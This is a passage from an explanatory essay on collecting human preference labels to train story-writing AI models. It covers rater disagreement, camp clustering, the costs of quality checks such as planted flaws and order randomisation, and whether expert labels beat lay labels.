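Most real panels fall between these two. Judges agree with themselves more often than with each other, and the gap equals twice the variance, from judge to judge, in the probability of choosing A, so it measures how divided they are. The designers in TASTE agreed with each other on 58 per cent of pairs. If designers shown the same pair again would also repeat their own choice 58 per cent of the time, the disagreement was all noise, whereas if they would repeat it 90 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement was taste.

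A model that learns to write like A gives everyone on the first panel a slightly better story, but it gives 40 per cent of readers on the second the kind of story they always reject. Two models, or one that asks readers what they like, could satisfy everyone. Chakraborty and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, argued in 2024 that a single reward model can't represent such varied preferences.

The natural alternative is to give each camp its own Bradley-Terry scores. If nobody knows who belongs to which camp, a computer can start by guessing, fit scores for each camp, move every rater to the camp whose scores best explain his choices, and repeat until no rater moves. This works only if the dataset records who made each choice and each rater judged many pairs. A rater who picks the spare story in all ten pairs has shown a taste even without a hidden repeat. Marco and colleagues used such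 records to find their two groups of readers.

There is less evidence on whether separate modelling helps in practice. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that remember what individual users like. With ordinary fine-tuning, one model scored .34 on a measure of how much individual preferences get lost. A version called PrefMoE, which divides the work among several specialised parts, scored .12. Those models dealt with images and users' stated preferences, so the result is only weak evidence about raters of prose.

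With separate scores, the developer must also use judgment, not statistics, to decide whether a camp has a different taste or, like the invented Ben, simply picks the longer story.

### Checks while collecting choices

In a hypothetical project, three experts each compare 1,000 pairs of short stories, at six minutes a pair and $60 an hour, so the labels cost $18,000. For comparison, *StoryAlign* (2026) reports spending about $10,000, including software, on story ratings by English students. The costs below are estimates for the hypothetical project.

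| Check | Extra cost | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 100 pairs unannounced | $1,800 | Any error a judge makes consistently |
| Conceal who wrote each story | Almost nothing | Judges who recognise the source from the style |
| Randomise which story comes first | Almost nothing | Biases about anything except position |
| Plant 50 flaws | $2,400 | Flaws that the organisers don't see as flaws |
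| Add two other professions on 200 pairs | $7,200 | A bias that all three professions share |

With 300 repeated judgments, the organisers would know the experts' average self-agreement to within about six percentage points. The repeats should come days later and in the opposite order, because judges who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, and the organisers will then mistake some of the noise in their choices for taste.

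The three annotators in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) didn't know which model had written a response, how the model had received its instructions, what score a computer had given the response or what the other annotators thought. Style is harder to hide from judges than these details. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges' preference for their own answers fell by a third to a half when researchers rewrote both answers in one style, but researchers can't do this when experts are judging style.

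Showing stories in random order turns a shared bias towards the first one into noise. Suppose judges prefer story A 60 per cent of the time, but one choice in ten goes automatically to whichever story comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 64 per cent of the time. If the order is random, it wins 59 per cent, which is slightly too low but no longer favours A because of its position. The organisers can also detect the bias, because judges will pick the first story 55 per cent of the time instead of 50.

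Of these checks, only planting flaws has a right answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested AI judges with crude flaws, pairing each story with its own words in random order, with its first sentence alone, or with a story written for another prompt. Asked which text was better, every judge reliably chose the story over the scrambled words. Asked which was more *creative*, every judge trained beyond the base stage failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. Human experts are very unlikely to make that mistake, but the result is a good reason to test the exact question as well as the judges.

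Experts need subtler flaws, such as a character who knows something she hasn't yet learned. Creating these flaws accounts for more than half of the $2,400. The flaw can also be a cue suspected of swaying judges. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses pairs of pictures in which one fits a description and the other is more typical but fits it less well. The equivalent for fiction would be a good story beside a copy with its freshest imagery replaced by stock phrases. A judge who prefers the copy has chosen wrongly, unless the original was overwritten and the stock phrases improve it.

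The checks don't cover that exception. The organisers will normally ask experts to decide what counts as a flaw. If every expert believes that good fiction shows and never tells, they will plant passages of telling as flaws, the judges will find them, and the whole panel will pass. The judges will also be consistent on repeated items, and concealing the authors will make no difference. Reporting results separately for crime editors, poets and MFA graduates will expose the belief only if one of those groups doesn't hold it. Readers from another country or a later generation might not hold it, as with the *Emmaus*, but a developer can't wait 50 years for the later generation.

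### Expert labels against lay labels

If experts' choices are worth their price, a model trained on them should write better than one trained on ordinary readers' choices. No published experiment seems to have tested this by training the same model both ways and comparing the writing.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Rewarding Creativity*. They had professional screenwriters make more than 4,000 choices between pairs of stories. On 500 test pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model matched the screenwriters' choices 54.1 per cent of the time, and a reward model that wrote out its reasoning matched them 68.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the reasoning model to train a story model. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 72.4 per cent of comparisons and the original's in 17.5 per cent, and the rest were ties.

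The gain can't be credited to the screenwriters, because no other model was trained on lay readers' choices for comparison. AI models also did much of the judging. For the first stage of training, Li and colleagues kept only about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first, and they later added pairs on which several AI models agreed. Their appendix attributes the preference data to AI models in general, so it is unclear how much of the trained model's taste came from the screenwriters.

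For a proper comparison, researchers would have experts and lay readers label the same pairs. They would then train one reward model on each set of labels and use each reward model to train a copy of the same writing model. They would need more lay labels than expert labels, or the lay-trained model might do worse merely because its labels were noisier. Based on the agreement that Chakrabarty and colleagues found on the quality of prompted AI fiction, about eight general readers per pair would be as reliable as one MFA reader.

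New experts and new lay readers would then compare the two models' stories without knowing which model wrote each one. If both groups preferred the expert-trained model, that would support Levinson's view that good critics can lead people to things they enjoy more. If each group preferred the model trained on the choices of readers like themselves, a developer who hired experts would be paying for a particular audience's taste.
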